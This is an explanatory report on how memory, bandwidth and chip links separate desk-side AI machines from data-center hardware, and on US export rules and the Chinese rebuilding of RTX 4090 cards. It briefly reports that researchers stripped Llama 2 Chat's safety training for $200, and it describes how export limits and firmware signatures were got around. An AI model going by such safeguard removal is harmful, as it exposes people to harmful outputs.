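# Desk-side AI machines and the line between consumer and data-center hardware

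## How memory and chip-to-chip links decide what a machine can run

Desk-side AI machines are computers that one person or a small office buys and uses outside a data center, with enough memory to run large AI models locally. Well-known examples are Apple's Mac Studio, AMD's Strix Halo computers and Nvidia's DGX Spark, and an ordinary PC with a powerful graphics card can give a similar result. A data center does the same arithmetic, but it holds hundreds or thousands of AI chips with fast links between them and serves many users at once. Governments now face the practical question of whether a rule can tell the two kinds of hardware apart, and by what measurement, because export controls and many proposals for governing AI apply to data centers but not to private computers.

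Regulators like to work through computing power ("compute") because, according to the usual argument described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they can detect it, withhold it and count it, which they can't do as readily with training data or model capabilities. The case for exempting private machines rests partly on privacy and partly on how few chips are built for AI data centers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set out much of the theory, recommends excluding consumer-scale hardware. It estimates that in 2022 data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule covering only those chips would leave nearly everyone unaffected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that to enforce a rule on small-scale use, inspectors might have to look inside consumer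 hardware and would need more precise methods to do it.

US export rules follow the same logic. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them in October 2023, it added an exemption for consumer chips. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a lower speed threshold alone would have covered gaming chips that officials did not want to control. The newest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, applies to whole facilities. It covers data centers that supply more than a set total of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

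All of this assumes that there is a line between consumer and data-center hardware. The 2024 paper warned that consumer hardware and the hardware of concern might become harder to separate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for AI chips with built-in compliance checks, acknowledges that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker at AI work than its best data-center chips. To see where they differ, it helps to know what limits a computer running a model. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, lists three limits: how fast the machine does arithmetic, how fast it moves data, and how much data it can store. The effects of these limits can be worked out by hand.

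### How large a model is

A language model consists of parameters: billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nearly all of them are weights, the factors by which the model multiplies its inputs, and people use the two words interchangeably. The machine needs the weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. Their size is

model size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

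where the division by 8 turns bits into bytes. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common format for released models. At 4 bits it takes up 35 GB.

Reducing weights from 16 bits to 4 is called quantization. In the simplest version, described in *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025), software divides each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to the nearest whole number that fits in the available bits. Four bits allow sixteen values. The software keeps one scale factor for each block of weights, and the processor multiplies by it to recover approximately the original weight. The scale factors also take up a little memory. *HyPAIC* (Ha, Rhee and colleagues, 2026), a design study from the memory maker SK hynix, gives a size of 562.5 GB for Kimi K2.5 in Nvidia's 4-bit format.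 Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) with a trillion parameters, so this is 4.5 bits per weight.

Rounding reduces accuracy, though less than one might expect. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a review of the field, reports that one widely used method rounds to three or four bits with minimal loss. *Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) treats two bits as a sacrifice of quality that graphics card owners make only to fit a model in memory. The examples below assume four bits, which is a reasonable assumption for what people run at home.

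Besides the weights, a machine must hold the key-value cache in memory. The cache stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) so far, so that the machine need not compute them again, and it grows in proportion to the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh put it at 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, which is more than the 4-bit weights take up. Some newer designs shrink the cache considerably; the one that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses cuts it by roughly a factor of ten. The operating system also needs memory. On a Mac Studio with the M2 Ultra chip, Benazir and Lin count about 75% of the memory as usable, so a 192 GB machine offers about 144 GB.

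### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model runs in two stages with different bottlenecks. In prompt processing, the machine reads all the tokens of the user's text together. In token generation, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before.

During prompt processing, the chip fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt, perhaps thousands of times. Fetching takes little time compared with the arithmetic, so computing speed determines how fast the prompt is processed. The minimum prompt length for this to hold depends on the chip. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates it as 240 tokens, or a few paragraphs, for Google's TPU v5e data-center chip by dividing the chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth (how many gigabytes it can read from memory each second).

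Generation turns this around. The chip fetches all the weights it needs, uses each of them for about two operations, produces one token, and starts again. Most of the time the arithmetic units wait for data. The ceiling on speed is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

and the bytes read per token are the weights in use plus the cache. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) has a good illustration of how lopsided this is. Nvidia's A100, an older data-center chip, can do 312 trillion operations per second. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits, that would be enough for around 22,000 tokens per second. But the chip reads 2,039 GB per second and the model weighs 14 GB, so a single conversation gets at most about 145.

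Suppose a machine has a memory bandwidth of 800 GB/s, about what Apple's Ultra chips offer, and enough memory for either of two large models. One is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token. The other is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Much of each layer in such a model consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them each time.

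| | Dense, 405 billion | Mixture-of-experts, 671 billion (37 billion active) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights at 4 bits | 202.5 GB | 335.5 GB |
| Weights read per token | 202.5 GB | 18.5 GB |
| Ceiling at 800 GB/s | 4.0 tokens per second | 43 tokens per second |

The mixture-of-experts model needs two-thirds more memory than the dense model but runs about eleven times as fast, because it uses 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion. All 335.5 GB must still be in memory, since the router may select any expert for the next token. Ha and colleagues take 50 tokens per second as the mark of a smooth conversation, so the mixture-of-experts model's 43 is close to comfortable, while the dense model's 4 is slow.

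These are ceilings, and real machines fall short of them by amounts that vary by machine and have to be measured. A long conversation also lowers the ceiling. With 16-bit values, the cache of a 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 128,000 tokens is about 68 GB, calculated from the model dimensions that Benazir and Lin list, and the limit drops from 4 tokens per second to 3. Benazir and Lin found that on Apple's chips the gain from smaller weights fades below a certain precision, because unpacking the numbers starts to take longer than fetching them. In some of their tests, a 2-bit model ran faster than a 1-bit one.

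Prompt processing has to be calculated separately from text generation, because a machine can be good at one and poor at the other. Each prompt token takes about two operations per active weight, so a 10,000-token prompt, about the length of a long report, needs some 8,100 trillion operations on the dense model. An M2 Ultra, at its peak of 27.2 trillion operations per second, would take five minutes before producing its first word. A chip with the A100's speed would need 26 seconds. On the mixture-of-experts model, the M2 Ultra would need about 27 seconds, again at peak speed.

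Data centers face the same bottleneck in generation, but a server that handles many conversations in one batch reads the weights once and uses them for every conversation. Each conversation still needs its own cache, so the gains are large at first and then tail off as the batch grows. A single user at a desk gets no such benefit, but does have a small advantage with mixture-of-experts models. Ha and colleagues observe that a big batch uses many different experts at once, so the server must read much more of the weights than one conversation needs, while a machine with one user reads only a few experts. Most frontier developers now favor this model design, and it suits a computer with a lot of fairly slow memory.

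### HBM, GDDR and LPDDR

Three types of memory matter here, each with a different balance of capacity, speed and cost. Data-center AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips with vertical connections running through them and mounted right beside the processor. Graphics cards use GDDR, which is soldered around the processor. Most desk-side machines that hold very large models use LPDDR, a low-power memory developed for phones and laptops.

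A useful way to compare chips is by how many times per second each could read its entire memory. This number is also the ceiling on generation speed for a dense model that fills the memory. According to the blog entry *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), it has stayed fairly steady over many generations of data-center chips, with one full read taking around 20 milliseconds, because designers want to read everything once per token and gain nothing from reading it twice.

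| Memory type | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Full reads per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia Rubin generation | 288 GB | about 20,000 GB/s | about 69 | *Entries for July 14, 2026* |
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 56 | Javat and Kazakov |
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 42 | Javat and Kazakov |
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 768 GB/s | 16 | Benazir and Lin |
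| LPDDR | Apple M2 Ultra | 192 GB | 800 GB/s | 4 | Benazir and Lin |
| LPDDR | Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 2 | Ha and colleagues |
| LPDDR | AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 2 | Ha and colleagues |

Only the data-center chip is high on both this ratio and memory capacity. Gaming cards resemble small data-center chips on the ratio, while LPDDR machines are very different. On capacity, the LPDDR machines come closer. An M2 Ultra has six times the memory of an RTX 5090 and two-thirds that of a Rubin chip.

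Memory cost is harder to compare because buyers pay for whole machines, but dividing price by capacity gives a rough figure. The M2 Ultra Mac Studio, at a launch price of $6,599, comes to about $34 per gigabyte, and a DGX Spark at $4,699 to about $37. The RTX A6000 card costs about $97 per gigabyte alone and $141 with a computer to put it in. For HBM, the nearest comparison is Nvidia's DGX Station, a desk-side machine with the data-center GB300 chip. Ha and colleagues put it at $80,000 or more for 748 GB, or at least $107 per gigabyte, but only part of that memory is HBM, so HBM alone presumably costs more. These prices come from different years and include the processors, so small differences mean little. But the Mac Studio and DGX Spark, which use LPDDR, cost roughly a third as much per gigabyte as the others, and that gap is probably real.

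### Unified memory and a graphics card's own memory

In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, separate from the main processor's. The PCIe bus connects the two at 32 to 64 GB/s, compared with about 1,800 GB/s within a card like the RTX 5090. The bus speed hardly matters as long as the model fits on the card. But if a dense model takes up 40 GB and the card has 32, each pass takes the card about 18 milliseconds to read its own 32 GB and another 125 to 250 milliseconds to read the remaining 8 GB over the bus. That fifth of the weights takes up nearly all the time, and the maximum speed falls to between 4 and 7 tokens per second, from the 45 that would be possible if the whole model fit on the card. Javat and Kazakov measured speed losses of over 90% in practice.

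A machine with unified memory has one pool that the main processor and the graphics processor share, so data doesn't have to be copied between them. The graphics processor can work on a model of nearly any size that fits in the pool, which on Apple's machines has reached 512 GB. However, the shared memory is usually LPDDR, which has lower bandwidth. Barrios (2026), in *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, calls the 546 GB/s of Apple's M4 Max "comparable to high-end datacenter GPUs". That is generous, since the older A100 reads almost four times as much per second, and a Rubin chip more than thirty times as much.

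### Why split models need fast links

Some models, such as Kimi K2.5 at 562.5 GB, don't fit on any single chip or on any machine a person could reasonably buy. Their weights have to be split over several chips, each of which computes its part and passes intermediate results on. Most of these results travel over the interconnect, the link between chips or between machines, which is nearly always slower than the memory. Benazir and Lin tested a pair of RTX A6000 cards that each read their own memory at 768 GB/s, while the dedicated link between them carries 112.5 GB/s. Two DGX Sparks connect through a 200-gigabit network port, which moves at most 25 GB/s.

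For a single user, the problem is often the delay before data arrives rather than the amount of data. A 405-billion-parameter Llama model passes 16,384 numbers per token from one layer to the next, about 33 kilobytes, which even the DGX Spark's port could send in just over a microsecond. But if the chips share the work within every layer, they must exchange results at least once per layer, and the model has 126 layers. With two exchanges per layer and a delay of a tenth of a millisecond each, every token would take about 25 milliseconds longer. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reaches the same conclusion for data centers. It finds that delay dominates communication time in fast generation and is the reason adding chips does not speed up a model indefinitely.

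Ha and colleagues estimate by simulation that eight networked DGX Sparks would run Kimi K2.5 at an acceptable speed, so a link can be useful without matching a data center's. Link speed is also a doubtful way to recognize a data center. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined the computing clusters it covered partly by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and a DGX Spark's link is twice that fast. But the order also required a total of 10^20 operations per second, which would take some 200,000 Sparks even if their fast 4-bit arithmetic counted toward the total.

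### Training, adapting and running a model

Which limit matters also depends on whether the owner wants to train, fine-tune or run a model. Training creates a model's weights from scratch. Fine-tuning, or adapting, changes an existing model with a comparatively small amount of further training. Running a model, or inference, leaves its weights unchanged.

Training a model takes far more memory and computation than running it, and here the gap between a desk-side machine and a data center is enormous and obvious. For a dense model with 13 billion parameters, *How To Scale Your Model* gives 26 GB as the size of the weights needed to run it at 16 bits. To train it, a developer might need 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the records that the training algorithm keeps about each weight, and around 2.5 TB for intermediate results. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size that the 2023 order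 singled out, would take an M2 Ultra more than 100,000 years at its peak speed. Renting enough data-center chips for that run cost at least $100 million in early 2024, by the estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

Adapting a model is far less demanding. The same paper describes how researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with a single graphics processor and $200, after which the model answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Running a model requires even less, often only enough memory if slow output is acceptable.

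*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that governments could probably exempt consumer chips, even though malicious actors could still use them to adapt and run models, because those actors would be unlikely to get a powerful model's weights as long as developers keep them on protected hardware. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose weights are public from the day of release. What someone can do with such a model at home depends mostly on how much memory they can afford.

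## 2022–2023: The first export rules and the exemption for consumer chips

The US government first separated consumer chips from data-center chips by how they connect to other chips. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule on sales of advanced chips to China. BIS argued that China was using such chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. The rule added two entries to the Commerce Control List, a list of goods that may need an export license. Entry 3A090 covers fast chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Exporters now needed a license to ship either to China, and BIS would presume denial for most applications.

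### Why the 2022 rule measured the link

A chip had to exceed two limits to fall under 3A090, one of which was on computing speed. BIS measured speed by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992.

The other limit applied to a chip's links to other chips. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the entry covered only chips that could send and receive a total of 600 GB/s or more over all these links. This included chips that could be programmed to reach that rate, so a software lock that a buyer could undo did not exempt a chip. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* gives the same figure and a starting date of October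 21, 2022. Traffic to a chip's working memory did not count toward the total, so the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, which determines how fast a model writes its answer. Limits on memory bandwidth came years later.

The A100 was just over the speed limit, and its links, which carry 600 GB/s, were exactly at the link limit. BIS presumably chose both limits with that chip in mind.

A test of the links between chips suited BIS's concern, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. BIS later described a typical supercomputer as thousands of processor cores in one place with a high-speed interconnect between them. A gaming card has little use for a fast link to other cards, because a game normally runs on one card.

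This worked well at first for the RTX 4090, which Nvidia began selling on October 12, 2022, five days after BIS released the rule. The card scores about 5,285 on the 2022 speed measure, more than the A100. But it exchanges data with other chips only over the PCIe bus, at about 64 GB/s counting both directions, or roughly a tenth of the limit. A speed limit alone would have put the card under export controls in its first month on sale.

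BIS also created a much lower tier for chips that reach either 8 trillion operations per second or a transfer rate of 150 GB/s, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. Apple's M2 Ultra performs more than three times that many operations, but the tier carries only anti-terrorism controls. These require a license for sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, and generally not for sales to China.

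### How Nvidia met the rule, and what BIS changed

Nvidia responded within weeks. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for the Chinese market, an A100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600. The processor kept its full speed, and the company said nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. In 2023 Nvidia followed with the H800, an H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. The H800's computing speed, about 15,800 on the BIS measure, was more than three times the limit. But a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without one.

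The slower link does not affect a model that fits on one chip. It slows training across many chips, though developers can reorganize the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, without waiting for that evidence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the chip entry. It said it had learned of chips below the 2022 limits that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The description fits the A800 and H800, though BIS doesn't name them there. The new text of 3A090 has no transfer-rate limit, although BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the parameter. Only the low tier still has such a limit, at 150 GB/s.

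BIS had received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and several were about how its measures were defined and calculated. One commenter noted that the speed measure counted "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked how to total the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. A third asked whether the wording might cover a component for a network router. BIS answered that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment and agreed that its speed measure was ambiguous.

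A commenter objected that a single controlled chip made an entire civilian computer subject to export controls, and asked BIS to exclude such computers unless someone had built the chip in to evade the license requirement. BIS refused, because exporters could then get a chip past the rule by installing it in something larger. A desktop PC with a controlled graphics card is therefore itself a controlled item.

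### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 rule uses two numbers. Total processing performance, or TPP, is the 2022 speed measure with a proper definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and uses the highest. If it contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. Many AI chips can also skip multiplications by zero, and makers often advertise the resulting higher speed, but BIS excludes this shortcut from the calculation.

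The A100 performs 156 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The RTX 4090 performs about 165 trillion, which gives about 5,285. BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, so nobody has to test the chip.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor silicon in square millimeters. Only silicon made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing processes, counts toward the area, so a chipmaker can't lower the figure by adding cheap silicon made with older processes.

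BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a company cut the A100 design into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the three together could do the work of an A100. Because speed and area would both fall by two-thirds, each part would keep the A100's density of 6.0, which is over BIS's limit. Cutting the design into four would avoid the rule, because each part would have a TPP of 1,248 and the density test starts at a TPP of 1,600.

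| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The first category, 3A090.a, covers what BIS considers the most powerful data-center chips. The second covers weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train a large AI system. BIS also extended the license requirement beyond China to other countries under a US arms embargo and to many that it lists for national security or missile concerns. It did so because reports suggested that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS presumes denial of license applications for arms-embargoed countries and approval for most buyers in the others, unless they are headquartered in an embargoed country.

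### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

Measured this way, gaming cards look like data-center chips. The following figures come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia product | Sold for | TPP | Density | Sale to China from November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Data centers | 15,800 | 19 | License, presumption of denial |
| L40S | Data centers | 5,900 | 9.6 | License, presumption of denial |
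| A800 | Data centers | 4,992 | 6.0 | License, presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Allowed after notice to BIS, if BIS does not object |
| RTX 4080 | Gaming | 3,118 | 8.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4070 | Gaming | 1,866 | 6.3 | Outside 3A090 |

Every product in the table meets the thresholds of 3A090.a, including the RTX 4070, which cost $599 at launch. The gaming cards all have a higher performance density than the A800 because Nvidia makes them with a newer process. Neither total processing performance nor performance density, alone or combined, separates consumer cards from data-center chips.

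BIS separated consumer chips from data-center chips by purpose. A note to the entry excludes any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip designed for gamers but advertised by its maker for data centers therefore loses the exclusion. A chip at or above 4,800 stays in the entry whatever its purpose, but if it isn't a data-center product, its exporter can use a lighter procedure called License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing).

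| | Data-center product | Other product |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | NAC, after notice |
| Lower TPP, but within 3A090.a because of density | License | Outside 3A090 |
| Within 3A090.b | NAC, after notice | Outside 3A090 |

BIS introduced NAC as an exception for consumer chips with AI capabilities, but it also covers data-center chips in the weaker category, as the bottom row of the table shows.

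A computer with a slower processor falls outside the entry simply because its TPP is too low. The graphics processor in Apple's M2 Ultra, for example, does 27.2 trillion operations per second, which at 32 bits gives a TPP of about 870. Memory isn't part of the calculation, so the 192 GB that let a Mac Studio hold a model far too large for an RTX 4090 have no effect on its export status.

### What an exporter sends to BIS

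The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set up the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) procedure in October 2023 and corrected it in April 2024 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The procedure applies to shipments of RTX 4090s to China.

1. The exporter checks that the product qualifies and that no other restriction applies to the buyer or the intended use. NAC can't override the rules on blacklisted companies or military users, for example.
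2. The exporter gets a written purchase order. Commercial samples don't need one, but samples for China still require a notice.
3. Before the first shipment, the exporter files a notice through the BIS online system. The notice has to give the chip's TPP and performance density, and include a data sheet or other document that shows what the maker designed the product for and how it markets it. An official BIS classification of the product is optional, although BIS says that having one helps.
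4. BIS and the other export control agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice. They look at the national security risk and can require a license. A funding lapse in the government, a catastrophe or a computer failure lasting several days stops the clock.
5. On the 25th day the system either issues a confirmation number or tells the exporter to apply for a license. The exporter enters the number in the electronic export declaration.

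One notice can cover many shipments if the product and the end user stay the same and the total stays within the quantity and value given in the notice. The quantity and value can be estimates of future sales, but the exporter needs a purchase order for every shipment. The 2024 corrections made clear that exporters must also notify BIS of sales to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever those companies are.

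BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, compared with about 200 additional license applications under the new rule. An exporter cannot treat silence from BIS as approval and has to wait for a confirmation number. The notice requirement covers only entry into the country, so someone who already has the cards in China can pass them on to another Chinese buyer without a notice, as long as no restriction on the new user or use applies.

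### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090 D

Nvidia told investors on October 17, 2023, that the new rule would affect the RTX 4090 along with its data-center chips. A week later it reported that the government had made the license requirement effective immediately for data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's list of affected products included the A800, H800 and L40S. Because the change covered only data-center products, the RTX 4090, a gaming card, kept the normal starting date of November 17.

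NAC was open to the RTX 4090 from then on. It is hard to know how often exporters used it for the card or how BIS responded, because the law generally prevents BIS from releasing confidential business information about individual exports. Rather than rely on NAC, Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China in late December 2023, with 14,592 processing cores, down from the RTX 4090's 16,384. Its TPP is about 4,707, 2% under the 4,800 limit. The exclusion covers gaming products below that limit, so exporters need neither a license nor a notice under 3A090 for the card.

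The RTX 4090 D runs language models nearly as well as the RTX 4090. It has the same memory capacity and bandwidth, so its maximum text generation speed is the same, and only prompt processing is slower, by about 11%. Buyers who wanted to rebuild the card with more memory, as Chinese workshops later did, also lost very little.

The 4090 D's exemption also depended on the test of purpose. Its density is about 7.7, so if Nvidia had marketed the same card for data centers, it would have fallen under 3A090.a, and a sale to China would have required a license that BIS presumes it will refuse.

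### What the marketing test catches and what it misses

The test works well against the maker of a chip. The L40S and the RTX 4090 use the same Nvidia chip design, with slightly different numbers of working cores. The L40S has no fan and relies on a server's airflow, whereas the RTX 4090 has large fans for use in a PC. Such differences appear in data sheets, so a company can't easily hide them from regulators while explaining them to customers. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to keep the classes apart. Data-center cards sell for several times the price, and since late 2017 the license for its gaming drivers has barred most use in data centers.

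BIS says it preferred this approach because it wanted to keep the new limits from covering more and more ordinary chips over time. Gaming cards get faster with every generation, so a fixed threshold that separates them from data-center chips today will not do so for long. The RTX 4070 and 4080 already exceeded the technical limits on the day the rule came out. BIS also faced commercial pressure. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it stopped companies from selling consumer technology worldwide.

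BIS left the cutoff fixed at 4,800, so the exemption doesn't cover the fastest consumer products. The RTX 4090 was already over the cutoff. Any faster gaming card needs at least a notice to BIS for sale to China, even if its maker clearly intends it for games.

BIS did not seem fully satisfied with the wording either. In the same rule, it asked the public how to define more precisely which chips are "not designed or marketed" for data centers, and how to narrow the limits to chips that raise concerns about training large AI systems. It also asked for technical alternatives, and its example again limited data transfer speed. A maker could build a group of up to 256 AI chips that communicate quickly with one another but can't exchange more than 1 GB/s with anything outside. The chips would identify each other by cryptographic signatures, with the keys in tamper-proof hardware. The group could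 train a small or medium model but would be of little use in a large cluster, and BIS raised the possibility of exempting it from the chip entry. The 1 GB/s limit would be much stricter than the 2022 test, which let Nvidia sell chips with 400 GB/s links.

The marketing test is weak because it depends on the seller's intention, while the risk comes from what the buyer does. A Chinese company can put gaming cards in a server room without changing how they are marketed. BIS separately controls goods that an exporter knows will go into a supercomputer in China, defined as a system that can perform at least 200 million billion 32-bit operations per second within about 1,180 cubic meters. Reaching that threshold would take some 2,400 RTX 4090s in one place. A commenter pointed out that an operator could start below the threshold and quietly add machines later. BIS replied that it doesn't expect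 exporters to get end-use statements from every computer user in China, only to look at the information they receive in the normal course of business.

Another commenter noted that Chinese customers could rent computing power abroad without importing any chips. BIS said it shared the concern and asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules. For gaming cards, the more immediate problem was inside China, where anyone with the right tools could turn a card that BIS treated as a consumer product into hardware that data-center operators would want.

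## 2023–2025: Gaming cards rebuilt for AI work in China

On November 17, 2023, the new US rule began to cover the RTX 4090. A week later, TechPowerUp (2023) reported that specialized factories across China were taking the cards apart and turning them into AI hardware. The cards had reached China before the deadline, and Nvidia had reportedly moved a large stock there in anticipation. The information came from users of a forum run by the Chinese search company Baidu, one of whom had visited a factory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*.

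These early conversions changed the RTX 4090's shape but not its 24 GB of memory or its computing speed. Workers removed the cooler, took the graphics and memory chips off the board, and soldered them onto a Chinese-made board with a slimmer cooler. The gaming version is three or four expansion slots thick, and its large fans blow much of the heat into the case. The new cooler takes up two slots and has a single fan, called a blower, that pushes hot air out of the back, so several cards fit side by side in a server. Workshops did the same with the older RTX 3090, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators*. The 3090 is much slower than the 4090 but also has 24 GB, which is enough for buyers whose models need memory more than speed.

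In early 2024 the Financial Times reported a factory manager's statement that his workers had dismantled more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. His main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled data-center chips before the October rule. The newspaper spoke to two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. Their accounts are decent evidence that the trade in repurposed cards existed and was growing, but the count comes from one manager at one site.

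The Financial Times also reported that gaming chips were a weak substitute when training large models. Data Center Dynamics repeats its explanation that they are less capable of high-precision calculations. That is only partly convincing, because an RTX 4090 does slightly more arithmetic per second than an A100 at 16 bits, a common precision for training. The slow links between gaming cards, which AI Business mentions, are a better explanation. An RTX 4090 exchanges data with other cards at about a tenth of the A100's rate, though this matters little to a small lab that runs a model on one card.

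### From 24 GB to 48 GB

By 2025 workshops were also doubling the RTX 4090's memory. The card's original board holds twelve 2 GB memory chips, all on one side. Larger chips of that type were not available, so the workshops used a longer board that holds twelve chips on each side, an arrangement Nvidia used on the RTX 3090 and uses on many professional cards. Each pair of chips shares one connection to the processor, so the capacity doubles while the bandwidth stays the same.

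A graphics card also carries firmware, built-in software that identifies the card to the computer and reports how much memory it has. Nvidia protects this firmware with digital signatures, but modders got around them with internal Nvidia tools that leaked after hackers broke into the company in 2022. Nvidia's ordinary gaming drivers accept the altered cards.

The rebuilt card closely resembles Nvidia's L40S, a data-center card built on the same chip design, which also has 48 GB of memory. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to export the L40S to China with a presumption of denial, and since then it has reviewed them case by case. The workshops change the memory capacity and the cooler, the features that had set the gaming card apart from the L40S. Neither affects TPP, so a 48 GB card scores the same as a 24 GB one.

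In China a finished 48 GB card sold for about $3,320, according to Tom's Hardware, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* gives a slightly higher price for a liquid-cooled version. That is about $70 per gigabyte, compared with $97 for Nvidia's older RTX A6000 workstation card. The conversion parts cost about $430, including $142 for a kit with the new board and cooler and $24 for each of twelve more memory chips. Most of the expense is the gaming card. The Russian repair technician VIK-on, who filmed a conversion, paid 180,000 rubles for his RTX 4090, and the kit and memory would have added 39,000. PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is (slightly) easier* converts the total to $2,583.

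Another Russian reviewer, who runs the channel My Computer, tested a card that a local workstation dealer was selling for $4,400. He linked it to Peladin, a Chinese maker of small PCs and graphics cards. In a half-hour graphics test, the processor held about 2.7 GHz at 70°C and the memory reached 86°C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The fan ran at more than 5,000 revolutions per minute and reached 65 decibels, a noise he compared to an airplane's. The card also ran language models and games.

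The condition of the parts is a more serious concern than noise, which is a nuisance at a desk but unimportant in a server room. Hardware Corner's *First Teardown*, which discusses the same review, notes that the memory chips looked new but that the graphics chip had probably come from a used card. VIK-on took his extra memory from broken cards. Quality probably varies from shop to shop, and buyers get no official warranty. A half-hour test of one card can't show how often such cards fail after a year of constant use, which a buyer would need to know before running them in a server.

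The business has since spread beyond China. In December 2026 GPU Lab, a workshop in Michigan, was offering to upgrade RTX 4090s from 24 to 48 GB of memory for $1,700, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Владельцам RTX 4090 предлагают увеличить память с 24 до 48 ГБ* (2026). GPU Lab tests each card for 48 hours and gives a 90-day warranty, which customers can pay to extend to a year. A Japanese repair shop sells a similar service for older cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*. Customers in these countries want more memory than Nvidia sells on a gaming card, and have no export rule to get around.

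### What fits in 48 GB

Hardware Corner reports that, at 4 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 19.1 GB and models with 65 to 72 billion take up 37 to 39 GB. The smaller model runs on an ordinary RTX 4090, while the larger ones fit only on the rebuilt card.

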